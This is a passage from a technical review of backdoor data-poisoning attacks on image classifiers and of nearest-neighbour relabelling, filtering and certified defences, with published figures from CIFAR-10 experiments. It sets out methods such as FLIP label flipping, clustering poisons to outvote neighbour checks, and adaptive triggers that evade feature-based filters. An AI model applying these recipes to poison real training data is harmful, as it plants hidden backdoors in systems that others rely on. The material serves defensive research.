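$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{poison}} \cdot g_{\text{attack}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{attack}} \rVert}$$

On CIFAR-10, altering 500 images (1% of the training set) gave an average attack success rate of 85.3% against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Altering 50 images gave 24.7%. Clean accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% without poisoning.

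If the encoder places these altered deer among other deer, their neighbour disagreement scores are near zero. An altered deer with 19 deer among its 20 neighbours scores 0.05, and a threshold strict enough to remove it would also remove all the clean images that score higher, such as cats photographed from odd angles. Relabelling doesn't help either, because the label is already correct.

The poisons may not stay among the deer. Turner and colleagues make their images hard to classify, and an image that is hard for one network may also sit near a class boundary in the defender's encoder. *Sleeper Agent* matches gradients, and the gradient for a network's last layer depends on the features as well as the error, so the matching could move the altered deer towards triggered trucks, at least in the attacker's own network. In both cases, some of a poison's neighbours might have a different label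 from it.

The main studies of the nearest-neighbour vote did not test it against clean-label backdoors, although this would be easy to do. The four attacks in Wang and colleagues' main experiments all change labels. The poisons in the Deep k-NN tests are clean-label but have no trigger, and Dey and Islam's attacker does not alter any images. The closest evidence is Huang and colleagues' visualization of SimCLR features, which suggests that the vote would miss clean-label poisons.

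### A backdoor made only of labels

The label-only attack of Jha and colleagues, FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), works by imitating an ordinary backdoor attack. It has three stages.

First, the attacker trains an "expert" model on conventionally poisoned data. For CIFAR-10, this means adding triggered copies of all 5,000 truck images and labelling the copies "deer". The attacker saves the expert's parameters at intervals during training. The victim never sees this model or its data.

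Second, the attacker looks for labels that would make clean images have the same effect on training. Start from saved parameters $\theta$. One training step on a poisoned batch leads to $\theta_{\text{poison}}$. One step on the same batch, with each triggered image replaced by its clean original and with adjustable labels, leads to $\theta_{\text{label}}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

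$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{\text{poison}} - \theta_{\text{label}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{\text{poison}} - \theta \rVert^2}$$

At this stage the labels are soft, meaning that an image can be partly a truck and partly a deer.

Third, the attacker turns the soft labels into ordinary ones. Each image's score is the soft-label value for its highest-valued wrong class minus the value for its true class. The attacker relabels only the $m$ highest-scoring images, assigning each to its highest-valued wrong class.

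The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of images. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The ripple is a faint wave of brightness across the whole image. The last row is for an attack that labels randomly chosen trucks as deer and uses the ripple as its trigger.

| Labels changed | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, ripple | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
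| FLIP, four corner patches | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| FLIP, three altered pixels | 10.8 | 21.2 | 29.9 |
| Random trucks, ripple | 7.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 |

Changing 1,500 labels lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 89.9% for the ripple. Random choice reached 94.9%, but only with 5,000 changes, which relabelled every truck in the training set as "deer".

An attacker using FLIP doesn't need to know the victim's exact network. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 gave 98.0% on a ResNet-18, but only 40.2% when the victim trained just the last layer of a large pre-trained network. Knowledge of the data matters more. An attacker who knew 60% of the training images reached 92.4%, and one who knew 20% reached 21.8%. Jha and colleagues estimate that the whole attack can take under an hour on one graphics processor.

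### Two filters fail and one works

Jha and colleagues tested their attack against three existing filters that search the features of a model trained on the poisoned labels. Activation clustering and spectral signatures failed, leaving attack success rates of 86.3% and 79.4% with 1,500 changed labels and the ripple, and above 96% with the corner patches. SPECTRE reduced the rates for the two triggers to 1.7% and 3.4%. It estimates how the features of each class normally vary, using statistics that a minority of outliers can't easily distort, and then looks for images that don't fit. Jha and colleagues recommend that practitioners use it.

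So the features of a poisoned model still contain usable evidence, even though a neighbour vote in them is nearly worthless, but using that evidence can mean deleting many correctly labelled images. SPECTRE normally uses the number of poisons, which a defender doesn't know, to decide how many images to delete. Dey and Islam stopped the truck-to-deer attack by deleting 20% of the images, which left a success rate of 0.97%, but 8,555 of the 10,000 deleted images had correct labels. On dog to cat, the same 20% cut left a success rate of 51.3%, and SPECTRE never caught as many as 90% of the changed labels, even after deleting half of every class. It does much better when given the target class, but a real defender wouldn't know this.

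### What correct relabelling would restore

FLIP is the only attack here that relabelling could undo completely. The attacker changes only labels, so correcting every changed label restores the original dataset. The attack success rate would then return to that of a model without a backdoor.

Deleting images with changed labels discards good photographs that relabelling would keep. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels in the truck-to-deer attack were on trucks, so even a perfect filter would delete a quarter of the dataset's trucks. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 were on dogs.

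Relabelling loses one advantage against FLIP. Relabelling a truck image that has a stamped trigger turns it into a counterexample to the backdoor, but FLIP images have no trigger, so relabelling them doesn't counteract the backdoor as directly. The defender therefore has more reason to worry about the false labels that remain.

### The neighbour audit against FLIP

Dey and Islam tested how well a nearest-neighbour check detects the labels FLIP changes when the attacker does not account for the defence. They used frozen features from the smaller DINOv2 encoder, set k to 20, and deleted every image whose label differed from those of more than half its neighbours. The attacker used the ripple trigger and changed 1,500 labels.

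For the truck-to-deer attack, the filter deleted 2,981 images and caught 91.3% of the changed labels. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 8.6%. For the dog-to-cat attack, it deleted 2,728 images but caught only 67.7% of the changed labels, and the success rate fell from 94.7% to 53.6%. Clean accuracy rose from about 89% to 92.0% and 90.5%, respectively, because the attack had lowered it.

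The first result is roughly what we would expect from the number of changed labels that remained. There were about 130, and Jha and colleagues got a success rate of 12.4% when they changed only 150 labels. For dog to cat, about 485 remained. Dogs and cats overlap in the encoder's feature space, so the label "cat" on some dog images is consistent with their neighbours' labels. The attacker didn't choose these images for that reason. A later section discusses how many such images an attacker can find on purpose.

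Dey and Islam then compared other scores by deleting the same number of images with each. A prototype audit compares an image with the average vector of each class, or prototype. If $f_i$ is the image's vector, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ and $y_i$ is the given label, the score is

$$\max_c \; f_i \cdot \mu_c \; - \; f_i \cdot \mu_{y_i}$$

It is zero when the given label is the best match and grows as another class fits better. The trimmed version, described earlier, leaves outliers out of the averages. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding mislabelled data, uses a classifier's predicted probabilities for each image. Here, those probabilities came from classifiers that had not trained on that image. The similarity margin, a finer version of the neighbour score, compares an image's similarity to neighbours with its own label against its similarity to those with the best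 competing label.

| Score | Truck to deer: AUPRC | Truck to deer: attack success | Dog to cat: AUROC | Dog to cat: AUPRC | Dog to cat: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.614 | 8.6% | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Similarity margin | 0.630 | 11.4% | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype | 0.968 | 0.4% | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.976 | 0.2% | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
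| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 51.3% | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

The prototype audits are clearly the best filters against this attacker. On truck to deer, the trimmed version removes the backdoor, and it can catch 90% of the changed labels while losing 69 clean images, compared with 8,555 for SPECTRE. On dog to cat, about a quarter of the triggered dogs are still classified as cats. The results for car to truck and cat to dog were about the same.

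### A better score and a worse model

Dey and Islam conclude that detection scores can pick the wrong defence. Some of their evidence for this is much better than the rest.

Choosing a defence by AUROC can lead to a higher attack success rate. On dog to cat, Confident Learning has a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype audit (0.959 against 0.951), but it leaves an attack success rate of 67.3%, compared with 25.7% for the audit. The same reversal occurs on car to truck. The neighbour score also has a higher AUROC than the prototype audits on dog to cat, but it produces a much worse model.

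They also point to cases where, of two similar variants, the one that detects better does worse after retraining. The similarity margin beats plain neighbour disagreement on both detection measures for both pairs, but leaves a higher attack success rate on both pairs. The trimmed prototype has a higher AUPRC than the untrimmed one on dog to cat, but does slightly worse after retraining. These differences in attack success are only about three points and could easily be chance. When Dey and Islam retrained the trimmed prototype's model three times on dog to cat, the results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

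AUPRC does better than AUROC in the comparison because it correctly puts the prototype audits far ahead, but it can't replace retraining. On truck to deer, the neighbour score and Confident Learning have similar AUPRCs (0.614 and 0.584), but the resulting attack success rates are 8.6% and 51.3%. On dog to cat, their AUPRCs are almost identical, but the attack success rates differ by 14 percentage points.

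One likely reason is that some changed labels matter more than others. Jha and colleagues found that the images with the highest FLIP scores made a much stronger attack than the same number of randomly chosen images. AUPRC counts every changed label equally, so two filters could catch similar numbers but leave backdoors of very different strength, depending on which labels they miss. Dey and Islam didn't check whether Confident Learning misses the most harmful labels, so this explanation is a guess.

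### No reliable way to choose k

The result of 8.6% on truck to deer also understates how well the neighbour vote can work, because k = 20 was a poor choice for that pair. Dey and Islam tried other values of k on it, retraining the model each time. With k = 200, which gave the highest AUPRC, the attack success rate was 0.7%. With k = 500 it was 0.3%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher too. With a larger k, the neighbour vote can come close to the prototype audit on this pair.

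They take the improvement from k = 200 to k = 500 as another case in which the detection score points to the wrong setting. The case is weak, because a difference of 0.4 points is only four images out of a thousand. As they acknowledge, changing k also changes how many images fall above the threshold, so the larger k may have helped simply by deleting more images.

On dog to cat the best k for AUPRC was 50, and k = 1,000 was much worse. A defender can't look up the best value, since computing AUPRC requires knowing which labels are false. Dey and Islam tried three rules that use only the scores:

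- Stability takes the smallest k at which doubling k hardly changes the list of suspects.
- Agreement takes the k whose suspects best match those of the prototype audit.
- Bimodality takes the k at which the scores separate most clearly into two groups.

The table shows each rule's k and, in brackets, how far its AUPRC falls below that of the best k. The percentages are the share of the dataset that the defender plans to delete.

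| Rule | Truck to deer, 3% | Dog to cat, 3% | Dog to cat, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 100 (0.001) | 1,000 (0.106) | 50 (0) |
| Agreement | 50 (0.008) | 20 (0.007) | 500 (0.069) |
| Bimodality | 1 (0.419) | 1 (0.190) | 1 (0.190) |

Bimodality is useless for choosing k. The other two rules are fine on truck to deer, where any k from 50 to 2,000 works nearly as well as the best. On dog to cat, where the choice matters, the better rule depends on how much the defender deletes. Deep k-NN's rule of setting k to between one and two times the class size would give a k of at least 5,000, far above the best value on either pair. However, that rule is based on a different attack and mostly on a dataset with 50 images per class.

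The threshold is just as hard to set. A rule that sets the cut-off from the shape of the score distribution caught 95.7% of the changed labels in the dog-to-cat case, but it deleted 5,917 images, more than twice as many as before. Dey and Islam didn't retrain a model on the remaining images.

### Relabelling remains untested on FLIP

All of these results come from deleting images. Dey and Islam did not test relabelling, but they name it as one of the more promising next steps. Their experiments cover only one dataset, one small network and one working trigger. Their version of the patch attack, which put a patch in one corner instead of four, had a success rate of only 32.4% without a defence. Wang and colleagues' method does relabel images, but they left label flipping for future work.

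The published counts give a rough estimate of the effect of relabelling. On truck to deer, about 1,370 of the 2,981 flagged images had changed labels and about 1,610 were clean. If the defender relabelled every flagged image from its neighbours, most of the 1,370 would probably become trucks again. But most of the 1,610 would lose a correct label, and about 130 changed labels would remain. The dataset could then contain around 1,700 false labels, more than the attacker introduced. On dog to cat, the same calculation gives about 2,200.

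These new errors would be much less dangerous than the attacker's, because nobody chose them to imitate a trigger, but they would still reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues' rule, which relabels only where the vote is decisive and deletes the other suspected examples, should avoid many of them. Against FLIP, it might recover most of the trucks without creating hundreds of false ones. Testing this would require little more than the features and labels that Dey and Islam already have.

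## Clustered poisons and the number needed to turn a vote

The poisons in a backdoor attack usually share one false label, the target class. If two poisoned images of trucks labelled "deer" lie close together, each adds a vote for "deer" to the other's count. If enough of them cluster together, the vote no longer corrects any of them. The values of k and η determine how many the attacker needs.

### Seven, eleven and fourteen

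Take the 2018 relabelling rule, which gives an image the winning label if at least a share η of its neighbours carry it. Let k be 20 and η be 0.7. Suppose a poisoned truck has $b$ other poisons among its 20 neighbours, and the rest are correctly labelled trucks. The rule corrects the poison only if

$$\frac{20-b}{20} \ge 0.7$$

so it tolerates at most six other poisons. With seven, the share for "truck" is 13/20, or 0.65, and the poison keeps its false label. With 11, "deer" wins the vote, but its share of 0.55 is too low to relabel anything. With 14, its share reaches 0.7, and the rule starts to relabel clean trucks in the neighbourhood as deer.

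Other values of η move two of these numbers in opposite directions:

| η | Poisons that block a correction | Poisons that win the majority | Poisons that get clean trucks relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 11 | 18 |

The first row assumes that a tie goes to "truck". Raising η to protect clean images also makes it easier for poisons to protect one another from relabelling. At η = 0.9, three poisons are enough.

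An image isn't its own neighbour, so a group needs eight poisons for each to have seven poisoned neighbours. An attacker with 1,000 poisons could form 125 such groups. If the attacker instead scattered the same 1,000 poisons at random among CIFAR-10's 5,000 trucks, each neighbour would have a 20% chance of being a poison, and only about 87 poisons would have seven or more poisoned neighbours. Grouping therefore raises the number of poisons that escape correction from about 87 to 1,000.

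Poisons must form slightly larger groups to get past a filter. Dey and Islam's filter deletes an image when more than half of its neighbours disagree with its label, so a poison needs ten other poisons among its neighbours to survive.

Repeated passes can easily undo a group of exactly eight. If the rule corrects one member for any reason, the other seven each have only six poisoned neighbours left, and the next pass corrects them all. A careful attacker would add a few extra poisoned examples. In groups of 14 or more, repeated passes help the attacker, because every clean truck that the rule relabels as a deer votes "deer" in the next pass. Those trucks don't carry the trigger, so they probably damage clean accuracy more than they strengthen the backdoor.

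An attacker who controls the images may be able to form a group without any optimisation, by submitting eight crops of one photograph, all with the trigger and the false label. Gröger and colleagues found that an encoder trained without labels matched photographs with their altered copies almost perfectly, which suggests that the eight crops would lie close together. But the defender could search for near-copies, and a network may learn less about the trigger from eight versions of one truck than from eight different trucks. An attacker who can change only the labels can't add copies and has to find images that already lie close together.

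### Class boundaries and a k of 2,500

The numbers above assume that all the clean neighbours are trucks. Near a class boundary, some of them already carry the target label. If four of the 20 are genuine deer, three poisons are enough to block a correction and seven are enough for a majority. A third class can also reduce the number of poisons needed. If six of the neighbours are cars, eight poisons outnumber the remaining six trucks, despite making up well under half of the 20.

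With a larger k, a small group of poisons can't win the vote by itself. In the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, k is 2,500, so "deer" needs 1,251 votes for a majority. If an attack has 1,000 poisons, each has at most 999 others to vote for it, and even a perfect cluster loses by 999 to 1,501. But if 500 of the neighbours are genuine deer, 751 poisoned neighbours are enough, fewer than the 999 available.

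The attacker can more easily exploit T, the share of votes above which the pipeline relabels a rejected image instead of deleting it. If T were 0.9, 250 poisoned neighbours would lower the share for "truck" to 0.9, and the pipeline would delete the poison. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, deletion alone left most of the backdoor intact. An attacker could therefore cluster most of the poisons to have them deleted rather than relabelled, and rely on a few dozen others that the vote accepts. Wang and colleagues did not test such an attack, and whether it would work depends on the actual value of T.

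A very large k also outvotes small classes, just as it would outvote the eight hairless cats. A defender who only counts labels can't distinguish a dense group of 1,000 poisons from a rare class with 1,000 members. Any k large enough to overrule the poisons will also overrule the rare class if the surroundings are the same.

### Clusters against a distance detector

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested clustered poisons against five filters, each of which deleted the 5% of each class that looked most anomalous. One filter deleted the points farthest from their fifth nearest neighbour. The attacker could evade it by placing poisons in tight groups of at least five, since every poison then has close neighbours, however far the group lies from the clean data.

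Clustering poisons does not defeat a filter that measures distance from the average of a class, because a small share of poisons hardly moves the average. Against such filters, Koh and colleagues designed an attack that searches for the points that most increase the trained model's error, considering only points that the filters would keep.

Adding 3% poisoned data raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so the filters would have looked sound to anyone who tested them only against attacks that didn't take them into account.

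Using nearly identical poisons, as a cluster does, doesn't necessarily weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker doesn't need varied poisons against two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression, when there are two classes. Copies of just two points, one in each class, can produce any model that a varied set can. The proof requires that, within each class, any point between two permitted points is also permitted. It doesn't cover deep networks, where varied poisons may still work better.

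These attacks aim to lower accuracy on ordinary test data and use no trigger, so they are not backdoors. Their results varied widely, even though the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. One version of the attack raised error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but barely changed it on handwritten 1s and 7s.

The neighbour detector also differed from the k-NN vote in that it measured distance and ignored labels, so a mislabelled truck among other trucks would pass it even without clustering. The vote would catch that truck, but it might do no better than the detector against Koh and colleagues' clusters. On Enron, 3% of 4,137 training examples is 124 poisons, or about 62 at each of the two points if the attacker divides them evenly. With k = 20, all the neighbours of such a poison would be copies with the same label, so its disagreement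 score would be zero. Clean examples would outvote the copies only once k passed about 120. The attacker has to round the points to whole word counts, which spreads the copies out a little and might lower that figure.

### Hard to optimise, easy to approximate

Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, proved that choosing the best places for a limited number of poisons is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their attacker adds points to the training set so that a k-NN classifier gives a chosen label to as many images as possible from a list of targets.

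With k = 1, a new point changes a target's label if it lies closer to the target than the target's current nearest neighbour. The positions where this happens form a ball around the target, so the best place for one new point is where the most balls overlap. Vartanian and colleagues proved that any method for finding that place could also find the largest set of nodes in a network with no two connected, which is a well-known hard problem. The attack is therefore NP-hard even when k is 1 and the attacker may add only one point.

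This gives a defender very little protection. NP-hardness concerns the exact optimum in the worst case, and an attacker can settle for less. Vartanian and colleagues' own attack is greedy. It searches for the best single location, puts enough copies there to change the votes, and repeats. It never needs more than $\lceil k/2 \rceil$ copies to turn a target, ignoring ties. If each search finds the best location, the number of targets turned is at least the following fraction of the optimum:

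$$\frac{1}{\lceil k/2 \rceil}\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

That is 63% for k = 1 but only 6.3% for k = 20. The guarantee also depends on solving the single-point problem, which is the hard part, so in practice the attack searches for a set time and uses the best location found.

The attack still worked well against a 1-NN classifier trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, where ten added points changed the labels of more than half of 50 targets. The search was limited to one minute per point on a 128-core machine. A classifier with k = 1 is the easiest to attack because a single point can turn a vote. With k = 20, each location could need ten or more copies.

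The attack was also easier in higher dimensions. On small sets of random data, the best single point turned an average of 2.7 targets out of ten in two dimensions and all ten in 32. When Vartanian and colleagues compressed the digits from 784 dimensions to 32, the attack became 12–26% less effective and the classifier's error rose by less than 1%. The smaller encoder that Dey and Islam use has 384 dimensions, so compressing its output might be an easy precaution. Neither study tested this, and features from a trained encoder may behave quite differently from random data.

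For attackers who flip labels instead of adding points, there is even a method with a provable guarantee. Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, divide the space into small regions in such a way that most points share a region with all their neighbours. Their algorithm tries every possible set of flips in each region and then combines the best ones. On $n$ points with two classes, the expected number of wrong predictions is within $\varepsilon n$ of the maximum. The running time is

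$$n \cdot 2^{2^{O(d + k/\varepsilon)}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset but is hopeless in an encoder's feature space. With $d = 10$, $2^{2^{d}}$ already has more than 300 digits. The result shows that approximation is possible in principle, while the greedy attack is the one to worry about in practice.

A backdoor attacker doesn't have to solve either problem. The goal is to keep enough false labels in the training set, not to turn the most votes, and groups of eight may suffice.

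### What a certified vote guarantees

The arithmetic that tells an attacker how many poisons to use also tells a defender how many a vote can withstand. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned it into a certificate, a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction. Let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $s_b$ the number for the runner-up. Each example that the attacker adds, removes or modifies can take at most one vote from the winner and give at most one to the runner-up. Ignoring the treatment of ties, the prediction therefore stays the same for any number of changed examples up to

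$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

A unanimous vote of 20 neighbours withstands nine changes. Ten could produce a tie, and 11 could reverse the result. With k = 5,000, which Jia and colleagues used in most of their experiments, a unanimous vote withstands 2,499. The certificate holds wherever the poisons lie, including in clusters. It can be computed from the poisoned dataset because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in both directions.

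Certified accuracy is the accuracy a classifier is guaranteed to keep under any attack of a given size. Jia and colleagues bound it by counting the test images that the classifier labels correctly and can certify. They compared nearest-neighbour classifiers with bagging and DPA, two certified methods that train many models on different parts of the data and combine their votes. One poison can corrupt several of those models, but it changes only one vote among an image's neighbours. On MNIST with 1,000 poisons, a classifier that takes a vote among all neighbours within a fixed distance had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's.

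Part of that lead came from certifying groups of test images together. A certificate for a single image is calculated as if the attacker used all 1,000 changes against it. But removing a training example labelled "3" takes no votes away from a test image classified as "7", so the attacker can't use the same removals against images classified as "3" and images classified as "7". Certifying images together improved certified accuracy by 15.1% in the same test. This works for the fixed-distance classifier but not for k-NN, where removing one neighbour brings in another.

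For most of these experiments, Jia and colleagues used a fixed formula that records edge directions in an image, because an attacker might have poisoned a learned encoder. When they switched to CLIP, a public encoder they assumed to be clean, the certified accuracy of k-NN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons improved by 43.0%. A larger k made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the number of poisons grew, but lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

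The certificate assumes a fixed k. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, note that defenders often choose k by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on parts of the training set. A poison far from a test image can then change the image's label by changing k, say from 3 to 5. The rules that Dey and Islam tried for choosing k are vulnerable in the same way, since they use scores that come from the poisoned data.

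Li and colleagues' method covers both the choice of k and the vote. Given a training set with up to $n$ poisons, it checks whether deleting at most $n$ examples could change the prediction. It first tries to prove quickly that no such deletion would, and if that fails, it searches the most promising deletions for a counterexample. On CIFAR-10 with $n = 150$, it settled every test case, while Jia and colleagues' certificate settled 10.0%. The settled cases include predictions that Li and colleagues' method showed to be vulnerable, whereas the older certificate can only confirm safety or give no answer.

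Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, certify something else, the size of the trigger. Their method adds random noise to the training images many times over, trains a classifier on each noisy copy, and takes a vote among the classifiers. For k-NN they can compute the result exactly without drawing the noise. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning label's probability in that vote, $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, $\sigma$ the amount of noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the attacker adds the same trigger $\delta$ to $r$ images, the prediction is certified when

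$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{r}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The certificate guarantees that the classifier's output is the same as it would have been without the trigger in the training images. The false labels stay in place in that comparison, so the certificate does not protect against label flipping, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge.

The triggers it can certify are also very faint. With $\sigma = 0.2$ (the value used for CIFAR-10), $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the limit on $\lVert \delta \rVert$ for 1,000 poisons is 0.008. The faint chessboard from Wang and colleagues' experiments changes every other pixel by 3 steps out of 255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its length is about 0.46, more than 50 times the limit.

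Weber and colleagues tested k-NN with k = 3 and triggers of length 0.1. They measured certified accuracy only on triggered test examples that had fooled the undefended classifier. Certified accuracy was 33.3–41.7% on the Spambase emails, 0.8–1.6% on MNIST and 1.6–1.8% on CIFAR-10. The image results are poor partly because this k-NN compared raw pixels. Even without triggers in the test images, it classified only 18.8% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

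### From a certified vote to a trained network

A relabelling defence uses the nearest-neighbour vote to edit training labels, and a neural network then makes the predictions. Jia and colleagues' certificate also applies to the editing step if the encoder is fixed and clean, because the defender can treat each training image as the input to be classified and count its votes. With k = 2,500 and up to 1,000 changed examples, a vote split between two labels is safe if the winner has at least 2,251 votes, or 90%. Under the 2018 rule, the winner's share must also stay at or above η, so a unanimous vote with k = 20 and η = 0.7 withstands six changes instead of nine.

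The certificate fails if the defender trains the encoder on the suspect images, as Wang and colleagues do. It counts how many neighbours an attacker can replace, assuming that every other image keeps its position in the encoder's feature space, but a poisoned image used to train the encoder can move all of them.

The certificate also covers only the labels and doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them will be free of a backdoor. Even if it proves that 99.9% of the labels are right after relabelling, the other 0.1% could include enough poisons to sustain one. The 32 poisons that Wang and colleagues' filter missed were enough. The attacker can also choose to poison images whose votes are too close to certify.

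One could try to combine the vote with a certificate for the network. DPA splits the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each, so a modified example can affect at most two models. Relabelling the whole dataset first would break this limit, because one poison could change the labels of images in many parts. Relabelling within each part would preserve the limit, but Jia and colleagues used 500 parts for CIFAR-10, each with 100 images, about ten per class. A vote among so few images would be much less accurate.

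RAB's theorem extends to the whole pipeline, at least formally, because it makes no assumption about how the classifier works. The defender would make noisy copies of the training images and run the encoder, the relabelling and the training on each copy. This would be more useful than RAB alone, because it would certify that the output is the same as if the attacker had changed only labels, which the vote has some chance of correcting. But Weber and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies for CIFAR-10. At the 3,372 seconds that Dey and Islam measured for one training run, 1,000 runs would take 39 days, and the certificate would still cover only triggers far fainter than the chessboard.

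A defender who needs a guarantee against a given number of poisons might do better to skip the network and use the k-NN classifier itself, since Jia and colleagues' certificate applies to it directly. This need not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where k-NN on DINOv2 features reached 96.3% in Dey and Islam's tests and the small network reached about 92% on clean data. Choosing k is again difficult, because the certificate covers only a handful of changes when k is small, and accuracy falls when k is in the thousands.

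## Attacks that change the features

An attacker can also try to move the poison away from the clean trucks instead of outvoting them. Suppose the trigger shifts a truck's vector so far that its 20 nearest neighbours are clean, correctly labelled deer. All 20 vote "deer", and the false label passes at any η. This works for a single poison as well as for a thousand, because the poisons don't need to form a cluster. The certificate of Jia and colleagues doesn't help, because it guarantees that a few changed examples can't alter the result of a vote, and here the clean examples already produce the wrong result.

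A trigger that changes the features is hard to find because the defender picks an encoder that responds to what a picture shows and ignores small details.

### A patch aimed at the deer

Wang and colleagues tested this attack on their own defence, which filters and relabels. Their attacker has the whole training set and knows the method in full, but can't interfere with it or see the encoder that the defender trains. The attacker therefore trains a substitute encoder with the same architecture and uses it to design the trigger.

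The trigger is a square patch in the top left corner, identical on every image. Let $\phi$ be the stand-in encoder, $T_u(x)$ the image $x$ with the patch $u$ pasted on, $A$ the set of training images outside the target class, and $\bar z_t$ the average vector of the target class. The attacker looks for

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; \frac{1}{\# A} \sum_{x \in A} \lVert \phi(T_u(x)) - \bar z_t \rVert$$

If the target class is "deer", the attack uses the patch that brings trucks, cats and other non-deer images closest, on average, to the centre of the deer images in feature space. The feature-collision attack on frogs had a similar aim but altered each image individually, whereas this attack needs one patch that works on 45,000 different images.

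Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both in per cent:

| Patch | No defence | k-NN vote | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 96.1 / 93.08 | 9.1 / 91.66 | 7.1 / 92.01 |
| 7×7 | 100 / 93.80 | 11.8 / 91.59 | 32.3 / 91.92 |
| 11×11 | 99.9 / 94.49 | 33.4 / 91.86 | 37.9 / 91.82 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is robust even to these attacks. That conclusion is fair for the smallest patch, although its 9.1% success rate is about twice that of a random 3×3 patch. It is generous for the largest patch, which still causes a third of triggered images to be classified as the target class. Clean accuracy is nearly the same for all three patches, so it would give the defender no warning.

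It is unclear how much of the increase comes from the optimisation. An 11×11 patch covers 12% of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with less than 1% for a 3×3 patch, and it might do better even if its pixels were random. Wang and colleagues didn't test a random patch of that size. They also don't report how many images they poisoned or how many poisons the vote accepted. The patch may have moved poisons in among the deer, as intended, or it may only have made the votes on them less decisive. In the second case, the method would have deleted poisons instead of relabelling them, leaving few counterexamples to the poisons that remained.

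The attacker also limited the optimisation by using a single stand-in encoder and keeping the patch in one place. The class average was a crude target, because a poisoned image only needs "deer" to be the most common label among its 2,500 neighbours. The attacker could also have run all 45,000 triggered images through the stand-in and poisoned only those whose neighbours were already most often labelled "deer", which would have taken very little compute. The 33.4% is therefore best read as a minimum for an attacker with this much knowledge.

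### Hiding inside the target class

Other attacks alter the features that the victim's own classifier learns. The defences activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE search those features for poisoned images that stand apart from the clean images of the target class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that an attacker can remove most of this separation by poisoning the data, without controlling training.

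Their attacker puts the trigger on images from every class but changes only some of the labels. The other triggered images keep their true labels and act as counterexamples, much like the relabelled poisons in the defence of Wang and colleagues. The model therefore has to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger, which leaves the features of the poisons closer to those of ordinary images.

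The correct labels also weaken the backdoor, for the same reason that relabelling does. The attacker compensates by using a weak trigger in the training data and the full one after deployment. One version, Adap-Blend, uses a faint picture of Hello Kitty cut into 16 pieces. Each training poison gets a random half of the pieces at 15% opacity, while test images get all 16 at 20%. Another, Adap-Patch, puts one of four semi-transparent patches on each training poison and two opaque ones on each test image. Varying the trigger also scatters the poisons, so they are less likely to form a cluster.

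Qi and colleagues mislabelled 150 CIFAR-10 images in each attack. They also added correctly labelled triggered images, 150 for Adap-Blend and 300 for Adap-Patch. The table gives the percentage of mislabelled poisons that each filter removed, with two ordinary attacks for comparison. The SCAn filter tests statistically whether the features of a class look like a mixture of two groups.

| | BadNets | Blend | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
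|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 | 53.8 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Activation clustering | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 96.4 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Attack success, no defence | 99.9 | 89.0 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Attack success, best filter | 0.8 | 5.7 | 62.0 | 93.1 |

Both parts of the design matter. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the Adap-Blend poisons. With the full trigger in training as well as at test time, the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time before any defence.

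The number of poisons has to stay small, because they become much easier to detect when there are about 1,000 of them. The attack also works less well on some networks, such as a VGG-16, where spectral signatures removed more than half of the poisons in both attacks. The mixing is also incomplete, since someone who already knows which images are poisons can still draw a boundary that partly separates them from the clean images.

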